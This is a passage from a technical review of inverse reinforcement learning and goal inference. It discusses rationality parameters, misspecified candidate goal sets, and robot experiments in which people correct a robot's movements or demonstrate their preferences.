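*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) introduces a method that learns a reward from ratings of a robot's behaviour, and compares simulated ratings with those of eight people. It reports that people often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar rewards, which a simulated rater would not do, but that robots trained on the human ratings performed only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. This suggests that ordinary inconsistency does limited damage to a method built to tolerate it. However, the experiment involved only eight people and a task whose true score was known, so it does not test strong systematic bias.

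Other recent evidence casts doubt on using a single β. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a model of risky choice with separate rationality parameters for gains and losses. When the odds were stated explicitly, the fitted values for people were 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, so their choices between losses were essentially random. When the odds were only implicit, both values were 7. An observer who estimated β from a person's choices between gains and applied it to choices between losses would overestimate the person's rationality, which is the kind of error that Ghosal and colleagues found most harmful.

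A language model that interprets what people want also relies on some model of how they choose. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of taking the higher expected value, but only 0.61 with what people had chosen. Less capable models assumed less rationality, and the correlation with the expected-value rule was 0.57 for Llama-3-8B. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to the human data. They suggest that editing may partly explain why models overestimate people's rationality, because it removes mistakes from much of the text that models learn from.

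By contrast, GPT-4o's conclusions about what others prefer closely matched the conclusions people drew. This agreement is useful for an assistant that should interpret a choice as a friend would, but the assistant and the friend may both be wrong about the person's preferences in the same way.

Studies from 2026 examine newer models, though mainly through the choices the models make themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models which reason before answering are consistently more rational than those that do not, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* finds that leading reasoning models are close to a rational decision-maker. In a study of economic and financial decisions, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences but were often rational in tasks about beliefs. These results suggest that models do not become more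 rational in every respect as they improve, and that not all of them treat people as perfect maximisers.

Better prediction of people's choices would not guarantee correct inferences about their goals either. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) notes that models have become better at predicting human behaviour, but finds that they respond differently from people to the features of the options. It concludes that agreement between human and model choices does not show that the same process produced them. A model could therefore predict a purchase correctly and still be wrong about whether the buyer cared about the price or the packaging.

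## Experiments that change the set of possible goals

The experiments in the previous section changed the assumed planner or the options and left the candidate rewards alone. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) instead assumed a noisily rational planner throughout and varied what could count as a goal. They compared each version of the model with the judgements of people who had watched the same behaviour. A high score therefore means that the model agrees with people, who may be wrong about the goal.

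### A figure in a maze

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations of a dot moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. Baker and colleagues told them the dot was an alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some versions it had a gap the alien could go through. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal.

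Each candidate reward function penalizes every step until the alien reaches its goal, so a perfectly rational alien takes the shortest path. In the fixed-goal model, the alien pursues one place until it gets there. In the changing-goal model, it has a set probability of switching to another place after each step. The subgoal model allows one extra square that the alien wants to visit on the way. Baker and colleagues also included a rule of thumb, the last-step model, in which the goal can change freely after every step and only the latest movement counts as evidence of the current goal.

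The models' predictions differed when an alien walked around the wall, instead of using a gap that led straight to B, and then turned towards B. Before the turn, participants thought A was nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. After the turn, they thought B was more likely. The changing-goal model also switched to B, but under the fixed-goal model A was still more likely because of all the earlier steps. The last-step model correctly switched to B after the turn, but just before the turn it had made A and B about equally likely, because the latest step was consistent with both.

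### One detour, two explanations

How an observer interprets a detour depends on the set of candidate goals, as a calculation with the driver from the first section shows. Suppose she cares only about time and takes a turning that leads past a post office and adds four minutes to her journey home. If she is just going home, a noisily rational driver takes that turning with probability 1 / (1 + exp(4β)), which is 0.12 at β = 0.5 and 0.0003 at β = 2. If she has a letter to post and the usual road would take four minutes longer, the probability is 0.88 at β = 0.5 and 0.9997 at β = 2. After seeing her take the turning, an observer who gave the errand a prior probability of 5% raises it to 28% at β = 0.5 and to 99% at β = 2.

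If the candidate set leaves out the errand, the observer has to treat the detour as a slip, which affects the estimate of β. If the observer starts out thinking that β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the odds in favour of 0.5 after seeing the detour are about 355 to 1 without the errand in the set and only about 3 to 1 with it.

Baker and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted each model to the participants' ratings. In the first experiment, the best-fitting β was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model, 2 for the changing-goal model and 2.5 for the subgoal model. Because the fixed-goal model allows only one fixed goal, low rationality was its only possible explanation for an indirect path. The table gives the correlations between the models' predictions and the participants' ratings in all three experiments, with the best-fitting β in brackets where Baker and colleagues report it in the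 main paper.

| Goal structure | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 (0.5) | 0.57 (0.5) | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 (2) | 0.95 (0.5) | 0.54 |
| One possible subgoal | 0.93 (2.5) | 0.58 (1) | 0.96 (5) |
| Last step only | 0.96 (2.5) | 0.91 (2.5) | 0.54 |

In the second experiment, 16 participants saw a longer path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models were bound to do badly, since they assign one final goal to the whole path and the participants' answers varied along it. This time the changing-goal model fitted best at a β of 0.5, the same value as the fixed-goal model, so a wider choice of goals does not always go with a higher β. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may be because they told participants in the instructions that scientists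 were unsure how the aliens decided where to go.

### Detours that recur

With enough subgoals, an observer can explain any path perfectly, even one that was full of mistakes. The third experiment tested what persuades people that a subgoal is real. The 23 participants watched the same alien make up to four complete journeys, then predicted whether it would take a direct or an indirect path from a new starting point. In some conditions, every journey detoured through the same square, though no obstacle required it.

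Participants increasingly expected the alien to visit that square again, and larger detours strengthened this expectation more. The subgoal model predicted both effects. The fixed-goal model always predicted the shortest path. In the changing-goal model, the earlier detours were changes of mind, so it predicted more of them at random. The same logic applies to the driver. At β = 0.5, one trip past the post office gives the errand a probability of 28%, and three trips give it 96% if she has the same goal every evening.

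Baker and colleagues suggest that people use the evidence to infer both the type of goal and the goal itself. For each model, they calculated the probability of all the movements in an experiment. In all three experiments, the model with the highest probability also agreed best with the participants. The movements in the first experiment were about 16,000 times more probable under the changing-goal model than under the subgoal model, while those in the third were much more probable under the subgoal model. An observer could therefore start with several goal structures and use behaviour to choose between them. But the researchers had drawn the paths themselves, and every model used the same kind of planner, so the calculation could not show that a detour came from a different way of planning.

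### The same detour as a habit of planning

Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the goal simple and attribute a person's detours to how the person plans. They assume that people choose between ready-made routines as well as single steps. Someone crossing a city may consider walking or taking a taxi and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. An observer who assumes the person considered every option might conclude that the person enjoys riding in taxis.

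In the model, a routine is a policy with rules for where it can start and when it stops. The person chooses among routines and single steps with the noisily rational rule, and the value of each choice takes into account that later choices are noisy too. The observer sees only the steps, so the method must add up the probabilities of every sequence of routines and single steps that could have produced them. The number of sequences can grow exponentially, which limits the method to small problems.

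Cundy and Filan tested it on a simulated taxi driver in a 5×5 grid. The driver knew how to reach squares next to the places where passengers wait, and went to one of those first even when a direct route was shorter. Each move normally reduced the driver's reward by 1, but there was no penalty for entering up to five of the squares, and the observer had to work out which. Cundy and Filan put the number of possible reward functions at about 6.7 million. That figure appears to count the same set of squares more than once, in different orders, and without the repeats there are about 68,000.

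After five journeys, standard Bayesian IRL gave the true reward a probability below 0.03. The method that allowed for routines gave it 0.55, even though it was given only that the driver knew at most three routines and that each led to one of 16 squares. When Cundy and Filan supplied the routines, this method kept giving the true reward a high probability as more journeys were added, while the probability from standard IRL fell towards zero. The test used one true reward and a driver who planned exactly as the method assumed, so it shows how badly inference can go wrong when it assumes the wrong planner, but not how often people plan this way.

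Cundy and Filan also used records of people playing Wikispeedia, a game where players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. After a player's first few clicks, the method had to choose between the real target and a random article the same distance away. A noisily rational planner chose correctly 62% of the time on average, and adding routines for reaching popular articles raised this to 66%. The best fit used about 150 routines. A rival method with hand-made features based largely on the articles' text still did better. They left out every game in which the player had used the back button, which removed many of the players' clearest mistakes.

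A driver may pass the post office on her way home because she has letters to post, or only because she knows the way from there. A self-driving car should stop at the post office in the first case and take her straight home in the second. Baker and colleagues' third experiment would not distinguish these explanations, since a person with only one familiar route would also pass the same place from many starting points. Giving the driver a map might distinguish them, because she would no longer need the familiar route but would still have to post her letters.

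### Short lists of goals and imperfect plans

An observer who can list the possible goals in advance can put more effort into modelling how people fall short of them. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* did this with lists of 3 to 20 goals. It uses the planner described earlier, which replans after each limited search, and sets the limit of each search at random. In one example, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It should have collected two other keys first, but it uses its only key on the first door and can no longer reach the gem. The method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem.

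The researchers compared this planner with a noisily rational one, not a perfect one. They used two forms of the comparison because computing the noisily rational policy was too slow in most of their environments. In the practical form, the calculation often failed to finish, and the noisily rational method then did little better than guessing. That result reflects limited computing power and isn't evidence against noisy rationality as a description of people. In the other form, the method received the agent's whole path in advance and used it to decide which situations to calculate. No real observer could do this while the person was still acting, but this form tests the assumption more fairly.

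The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and after three quarters of the path. The noisily rational planner is the one that was given the path in advance.

| Task | Goals | Limited search, ¼ | Noisily rational, ¼ | Limited search, ¾ | Noisily rational, ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
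| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The limited-search planner was usually better early on, but by the three-quarter point the noisily rational planner ranked the true goal first more often in every task. This happened even though the test paths were either optimal or came from the limited-search planner itself. With a short list of distinct goals, the wrong planner may still rank the true goal first, given enough behaviour.

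The planners differed more in the probability they assigned to the true goal. At three quarters of the path in the server task, this probability was 0.87 with limited search and 0.53 with the noisily rational planner. It was also higher with limited search in the gem and spelling tasks, but lower in the taxi task. Some of this difference may come from the noise setting, which the researchers kept at 1 for the noisily rational planner.

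The limited-search method also came closer to human judgement. Eight people watched ten paths in the gem task, six of which involved mistakes or failure. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-search method and 0.51 with the noisily rational method. When an agent turned back to fetch a forgotten key, people quickly changed their minds about its goal. The noisily rational method kept favouring the old goal, because it treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly likely random action.

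The researchers then applied their method to agents that did not plan the way it assumes. Five people supplied 30 paths each. Three-quarters of the way through a path, the method ranked the person's true goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% of the time in the spelling task. Guessing would score 33% and 20%, respectively. Among simulated agents, the lowest score was 43%, for those that judged their progress in the spelling task very crudely. The researchers point out that such erratic behaviour contains less information about the goal, so the method's wrong assumption about planning explains only part of the low score.

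### Several ways to reach each goal

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, also start from a finite list, such as the meals that a person might be cooking. They replace the single planner with a bank of policies for each goal, covering realistic ways to pursue it. The probability of an action a under goal g is the average over the bank:

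P(a | s, H, g) = (1/n) × Σ πᵢ(a | s, H)

Here n is the number of policies in the bank, πᵢ is one of them, s is the current state and H is the history of the interaction. The robot uses this average as the likelihood in Bayes' theorem, starting from a uniform prior.

A robot that uses a bank of policies does not mistake an unusual order of steps for a different goal if someone has put that order in the bank. But the contents of the bank affect the inference about goals. Suppose half of the policies for an omelette begin with cracking eggs and half with chopping onions, while every policy for pancakes begins with cracking eggs. If the robot considers only these two meals and sees the person crack an egg, the probability of an omelette falls from one half to one third. Without the policies that start with onions, it would have stayed at one half. The robot also gives the policies equal weight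 in the average at every step, so it does not learn which ones the person tends to follow.

Ghose and colleagues use the banks to choose where to look for evidence. Pancakes and muffins both start with mixing batter, so watching that stage doesn't show which one the person is making. The robot calculates how much the average policies for different goals disagree in each state, and steers the person towards the states where they disagree most, while still working on the task. They report that robots inferred goals earlier and more accurately this way than with rival strategies, in a cooking task with up to 30 meals and in a game of hide-and-seek. The method assumes that the person never changes goal partway, an assumption that Baker and colleagues' participants did not make about the aliens.

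### Candidate sets that grow

An experimenter can write a short list of possible goals, but an observer of everyday life may have to consider far more goals than it could work out plans for. Some of the researchers who developed the limited-search method studied this problem with the spelling task in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024). They asked people to guess which word someone was building from lettered blocks. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, so there were between 145 and 807 candidates instead of the earlier five.

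Their method starts with a few guesses based on what the person has already built. If "ink" is on the table, it may propose "pink", using statistics on which letters tend to go together. It then checks whether someone spelling that word would plausibly have made the moves so far. If the person puts a t on top of the p, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the p is buried. The method drops such words and proposes new ones after each move.

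Each new guess receives a weight:

weight = P(goal, plan, behaviour) / Q(goal | latest state and action)

Q is the probability that the method would propose that word. Dividing by Q stops a word from gaining probability just because the method proposes it often. With enough guesses, the result approaches the posterior over the full dictionary. Keeping only two or three words at a time saves computation, and it is much less restrictive than permanently removing the others because a later move can bring any of them back.

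One hundred people took part, and 50 of them saw each of the 16 scenarios. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their guesses with those of three methods. The first considered every word in the dictionary and modelled the person's planning. The second, which was new, modelled planning for only a few proposed words. The third proposed words without checking them against a planner. Scores measured the overlap between two probability distributions, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for identical distributions. The new method scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many words it held at once, compared with 0.31 for the full dictionary and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals alone. Two groups of people scored 0.44 when compared with each other.

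These differences are small, and excluding some participants' responses may have helped the new method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 139 of the 800 responses because people had added guesses without ever removing any, and 36 more because people had never updated their guesses. A method that discards implausible goals would poorly fit the responses of people who hold on to them.

The effect of planning is clearer in the accuracy results. When the proposals completed the most recently built tower, the average probability of the true word was between 0.16 and 0.18 with a planner and between 0.13 and 0.14 without one. When they completed any tower on the table, it was between 0.12 and 0.16 with a planner and about 0.07 without one. A planner therefore helped most when the proposals were poor. Considering only a few words had less effect on accuracy, since the new method was about as accurate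 as the one that searched the full dictionary.

### Varying the goals and the planner together

Baker and colleagues varied both assumptions to some extent by fitting every goal structure over a range of β. They report that the results were not sensitive to the exact settings. In the third experiment, for instance, the subgoal model agreed closely with people whenever β was at least 2 and the prior probability of a subgoal was not extremely high. The fixed-goal model's correlation with people in that experiment was about zero even in cross-validated fits, so tuning β could not make up for the lack of subgoals.

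The spelling study contains a more systematic test. To set up their model, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried five goal priors, five values of β from ¼ to 4, seven planning budgets from 5 to 500 search steps, two search strategies and two intervals between rounds of planning, which makes 700 combinations. The priors ranged from the frequency of each word in ordinary text to much flatter versions of that distribution. For every combination, they calculated the posterior over the full dictionary and measured its overlap with people's guesses.

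Ordinary word frequencies fitted substantially worse than a moderately flattened prior, which suggests that people expect rarer words in a word game than in conversation. Letting the new method hold more words at once did not make up for the worse fit from ordinary frequencies. Larger planning budgets improved the fit, and the chosen value of β was 1. The simpler search strategy fitted slightly better than the more informed one, so people may not imagine another person's search in detail when there are hundreds of possible goals.

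The test changed how probable each word was but not which words were possible, and it rewarded agreement with people over accuracy. But it shows that an observer with the right list of goals and a reasonable planner can still reach different conclusions than people do because of its goal prior.

### Letting a language model propose the goals

Letter statistics can suggest words, but not the reasons someone might have boiled a kettle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose extracting the necessary knowledge from language models, whose training text describes many uses of boiling water. The extracted model would quickly generate candidate goals, and a planner would then check them as before.

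This would remove the need to write a list by hand, but it would raise problems that did not arise in the spelling task. A language model can describe one goal in many ways, such as "make tea" and "have a cup of tea", and the correction for easy guesses needs the total probability of all these descriptions. The observer also still needs a goal prior. Basing it on how often people write about each goal would repeat the choice of prior that fitted worst in the spelling task.

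The proposals could also contain a hidden assumption about the planner. If someone walks to the wrong shop, a language model may suggest only goals that the shop would satisfy. The real goal would then be missing from the candidates, so the part of the method that allows for mistakes could not consider it. Liu and colleagues found that language models overestimate people's rationality, which gives some reason to expect this. One precaution would be to ask for goals based on the situation as well as the behaviour, so that the candidates include some that the person is pursuing badly.

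### Goals that people invent

All of these methods treat a goal as existing before the behaviour and explaining it. Gershman (2025) argues in *Subjective functions* that people also create goals as they go along, and that a theory of intelligence should explain how they choose them. He cites an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils on the wall, some within easy reach and some that they had to jump for. Most children took an easy pencil when the researchers asked for one, but they behaved differently when the researchers invited them to play. A high pencil is the efficient choice for a child who has decided to play at jumping, but an observer who considers only the goal of getting a pencil would have to call it a mistake.

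Gershman calls such behaviour conditional rationality, a term from earlier work meaning that people choose their own goals and then pursue them efficiently. If he is right, once a person's goal is known, it may be reasonable to assume that they pursue it near-optimally, but any list of possible goals written in advance is likely to be too short.

He also proposes a rule for how people might choose goals. Each goal g has a value V, the total reward that the person will actually collect by pursuing it, and an estimate V̂ of what the person expects to collect. A person who seeks pleasant surprises prefers goals with a large difference:

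U = V − V̂

Once she has learned to reach a goal reliably, the difference shrinks to zero and she looks for another goal. This would explain why someone who has solved a maze does not keep returning to the exit. An observer who assumes that her reward function is fixed would take her leaving the exit as a sign that she never valued it much.

Inference remains possible despite this objection. Gershman notes that one can always model a person who chooses her own goals as having a single fixed reward, by including her internal state in the description of the world. An observer could then infer her rule for choosing goals, which may be simpler than listing every goal she might choose. But under Gershman's rule, the observer would need to know how much she expected from each goal. Her behaviour alone may not reveal that, since she could abandon a maze because she has mastered it or because she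 wrongly believes she never will.

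## When the person's real goal is missing from the candidates

If Gershman is right that people invent goals as they go along, an observer's list of candidates will often leave out the real one. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that lists of features also inevitably miss things the person cared about. A posterior divides probability only among the listed candidates, so when the true goal is missing, the others receive the probability it would have had.

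### The closest wrong candidate

Suppose the guest from the drinks example likes tea and coffee equally, but the host considers only "tea only", "coffee only" and "juice only". Over 100 visits, the guest takes tea 54 times, coffee 44 times and juice twice. With equal priors, counting the drinks as before gives these odds in favour of "tea only" over "coffee only":

e^(β × (54 − 44)) = e^(10β)

At β = 3, this is about 10¹³ to 1. Yet the ten extra teas are not meaningful, because a guest who likes both drinks equally and chooses between them 98 times will favour one by ten or more in over a third of cases. If the counts had been reversed, the host would have been just as sure of "coffee only". Only an exact tie, which has a probability of about 8%, would have left the host undecided. The mistake matters when the tea runs out, because a host who is certain of "tea only" has no reason to offer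 coffee instead of juice.

In general, the posterior moves towards the candidate whose predictions are closest to the real behaviour. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(a) × ln [ P(a) / P_R(a) ]

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and P_R(a) is the probability under candidate R. The divergence is zero if the two always match. Otherwise, it is the candidate's average penalty per choice for predicting badly. These penalties add up, so the odds favoring the candidate with the lower divergence grow exponentially with the number of choices times the difference between the two divergences.

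Suppose that coffee is worth 0.9 to the guest, tea is worth 1, and β really is 3. The divergence is 0.63 for "tea only", 1.06 for "coffee only" and 2.22 for "juice only". The odds of "tea only" over "coffee only" grow by a factor of about 1.5 per drink on average, so the posterior approaches certainty in "tea only", a goal that gives coffee no value. If the guest likes the two drinks equally, "tea only" and "coffee only" tie at 0.84. The posterior then never settles, and swings between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other depending on which drink the guest has chosen more often so far.

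Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a general version of this result in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) use examples to show that the usual assumptions aren't enough for the general result to hold. This problem doesn't arise when the candidates are a list of three drinks.

According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a posterior remains valid even when every candidate is false, but only for someone who accepts its way of scoring beliefs, which rewards a candidate for giving high probability to what was observed. A host who wants to find out what a guest would enjoy has reason to reject that way of scoring.

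One remedy is to trust the data less by raising the likelihood to a power α below 1. Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, prove that if there is a small chance that the model is wrong, some α below 1 brings the reported posterior closer, on average, to the one a correct model would give. With α = 0.1, the host's odds fall from 10¹³:1 to about 20:1. But "tea only" still leads, because lowering α makes the host less confident without adding the missing goal.

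### Good predictions from the wrong goal

KL divergence only compares behaviour, so the closest candidate can be badly wrong about what the person wants. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans made this point in a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL. In one of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. An observer who knows about the goal could predict every day correctly, but even small errors about how the plan works could make their predictions less accurate than the first observer's. If a shortcut became available, though, the person would take it, while the first observer would wrongly expect more boring work.

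Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that understanding the goal better should allow finer predictions, such as which parts of the task the person does most carefully. They call this reasonable but point to language modelling, where models that treated text as a simple sequence had predicted words better than models built on grammatical structure. They suggest that an observer might give extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the goal, which in the example would be what the person does when offered the shortcut.

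### Low rationality as a warning

The host could notice that something is wrong by estimating β instead of fixing it at 3. Under "tea only", the β that best fits 54 teas in 100 visits is about 0.85. If the host adds "tea and coffee equally" as a candidate, its best-fitting β is 3.2, and the 100 choices become about ten billion times more probable than under "tea only" with β at 0.85.

A host who knows that guests usually choose with a β of about 3 should therefore be suspicious of a β of 0.85. But even at 0.85, the posterior odds of "tea only" over "coffee only" are about 5,000 to 1. If β is instead fitted separately for each goal, giving 0.45 for "coffee only", the odds are still nearly 700 to 1. A low β weakens the evidence from each drink, but the combined evidence from 100 drinks is still strong.

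Bobu and colleagues, whose rule for comparing values of β appeared in the drinks example, tested this kind of warning on a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot represents each path by three features: its efficiency, its closeness to the table and its distance from a laptop. The candidates combine 19 weightings of these features with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and all combinations start equally likely. The robot calculates the likelihoods by comparing each demonstration with 1,500 other paths, which the researchers generated by optimising paths for random weightings.

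If no weighting explains a demonstration, the probability moves to the lowest values of β, so the robot's beliefs about the goal stay near the prior. This didn't protect the host because "tea only" explains some of the guest's behaviour, which keeps β well above zero.

Twelve people moved the arm by hand with a particular aim in mind. The table gives the results.

| The person's aim | Does the robot know the feature? | Inference from one demonstration | Inference from all twelve |
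|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct goal and high β in ten of twelve cases | Correct goal, β about 1 |
| Keep the cup away from the person's body | No | No clear goal, low β | No clear goal, even lower β |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | For some, "avoid the laptop" with high β; for others, no clear goal | "Avoid the laptop" slightly ahead, with low confidence |
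| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several goals possible | Correct goal, fairly high β |

The warning worked as intended in the first two cases. In the third, the new starting position meant that some people who steered the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop. The robot could therefore explain their movements well, but wrongly, as avoiding the laptop. Other people passed close to the laptop, which contradicted this explanation, so the robot needed varied demonstrations to lower its confidence.

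The fourth case had the opposite problem. The robot adds up the distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path drops straight to the tabletop and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so they looked irrational even though they were pursuing a goal on the robot's list.

### When the person pushes the robot

A person can also correct a robot while it is moving. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier paper on the same problem, describes someone who pushes a robot's arm because she wants it further from her body. If the robot's candidate goals involve only the arm's distance from the table, it will treat any change in height as deliberate and learn a preference she doesn't have.

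The full calculation is too slow to run during a push, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β̂ = k / [ 2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) ]

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. Pushing the cup straight down is an efficient way to bring it closer to the table and gives a high β̂, while a mostly sideways push that lowers the cup a little gives a low β̂.

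To find out which values of β̂ to expect, the researchers had another twelve people make single corrections, then varied which features the robot's model included. The estimates were significantly higher when the model included the feature being corrected (p = 0.0017), and more spread out because some people corrected the robot more skilfully than others. The robot uses these results to turn β̂ into a probability that a feature in its model explains the correction, and changes its weights in proportion to that probability.

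In the main study, twelve people corrected either the height of the cup or its angle, and in half of the tasks the robot did not know the feature they were correcting. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when the robot knew the feature. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they were not significantly more likely to say that it had done the task as they wanted. Estimating β helped the robot avoid learning something false, but the robot still couldn't learn to hold the cup upright when it did not know about the cup's angle.

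### A missing goal or a careless person

A low β alone does not show whether the person's goal is missing from the list or the person is careless. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell whether the list of goals or the model of the person's choices is wrong. Their formula for pushes gives a lower β when a person uses more force than necessary, but someone who clumsily corrects a known feature does this too. The difference may not matter if the robot is only deciding whether to ignore a push, but it does if the robot then has to decide whether to look for a new goal or ask the person to try again more carefully.

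The pattern of the apparent mistakes is more informative than their number. A careless guest who likes only tea has no reason to prefer coffee to juice, so the 46 other drinks should be split about evenly between the two. But the guest took 44 coffees and two juices. The chance of a split at least that uneven is about one in 30 billion, so the host can rule out random carelessness.

But people's systematic mistakes also leave patterns. If the host keeps tea and coffee in identical pots, a guest who wants only tea could pour coffee on nearly half of the visits and almost never take juice. The host would see the same counts and infer the same low β, even though the guest's real goal was among the candidates.

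Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which the missing piece is a bias. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Finishing it gives her a reward of unknown size, minus 1 for the effort and a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, but Alice puts it off until the last day.

Two observers each inferred Alice's reward along with the amount of noise in her choices. The first assumed that she was otherwise rational. After six days, this observer was very confident that the reward was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished the work on day nine, the estimate jumped back almost to where it had started, because the observer now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second observer allowed for the possibility that Alice overvalues the present, and never became confident that she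 didn't care about the reward. The first observer's candidate goals had included the correct one throughout. Adding more goals to explain the apparent noise would have made the inference worse, for example by suggesting that Alice enjoys working close to a deadline.

A change of mind can also look like a missing goal. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a robot tracks which of a person's past actions might still be relevant. If no such set of actions fits any of its candidate goals, it infers that the person has switched goals. A robot like this with only single-drink goals could mistake a guest who likes both tea and coffee for someone who keeps changing their mind.

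The person may also know something the observer has not recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a hidden factor to the reward for each recorded sequence of behaviour and measures how large the factor must be to explain what the person did. If a small factor is enough, the observer has more reason to trust the recorded information. According to the paper, however, the size means little unless the researcher carefully restricts how the factor can affect the reward, which adds another restriction on the possible rewards.

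A high β also doesn't show that the list of candidates is complete. Bobu and colleagues expect a missing goal to be harder to detect as the list grows, because some candidate will nearly always fit. The reward R_π from the 2018 proof is the extreme case, since it fits any behaviour perfectly and would never trigger the warning.

### Asking about a neglected feature

A single β averages over everything the person cares about, which can hide the source of the problem. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β:

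P(path) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(path) )

Here φᵢ is a feature of the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably the person attends to it while demonstrating. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup level may pass a laptop at widely varying distances. She may not care about the laptop (θᵢ close to zero), or she may care but be too focused on the cup to show it (βᵢ close to zero). Demonstrations of the same kind reveal only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ, just as they reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards.

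The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. It judges whether the variation is wide using simulations in which a planner either optimises the feature or ignores it. A language model supplies a prior over which features people are likely to care about in the task. The robot then tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. This raises βᵢ without changing what the person wants, so the new demonstrations can reveal θᵢ. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues found that asking these questions produced significantly more accurate rewards than asking random questions or collecting more demonstrations.

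The interpretation also assumes that a question directs people's attention without suggesting an answer. Someone who doesn't mind where the cup goes might start avoiding the laptop because the robot mentioned it. Another limitation is that the robot can only ask about features already on its list, so a robot with no concept of distance from a person's body could not ask about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which starts from the same kind of detection and looks for the best way to resolve the doubt, has the same limitation.

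### Teaching a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets people add a feature to the list. When a correction gives a β below some threshold, the robot asks for feature traces, which are movements that start where the missing feature is strongest and end where it is absent. To teach a robot to avoid a laptop, a person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves the arm away, several times in different directions. A neural network learns to assign each position a number that decreases along every trace. The robot adds this number to its features and returns to the correction it could not explain.

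They tested the method on three tasks in which a robot arm knew two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. With every amount of data they tried, the learned reward was closer to the truth than one a neural network learned directly from demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data points. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. The results were much better than an untrained network and not significantly worse than those of experts (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a difference. A longer account, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also applies the method to rewards learned offline.

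The researchers had told participants which features to teach, and all of them had a technical background. Someone who is just annoyed with a robot may not know which feature is missing, or may want something like "comfort" that is hard to show by moving an arm. The method also assumes that people are noisily rational when they give traces, so its repair to the list of goals depends on a model of how people choose actions. The robot asks for a new feature when β is low, so a clumsy push could lead it to ask for one that doesn't exist.

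New features can also be confused with one another, as distance from the laptop and distance from the body were. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's path fixed and have the person move the objects until the path is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the cup cannot be what made the path unacceptable.

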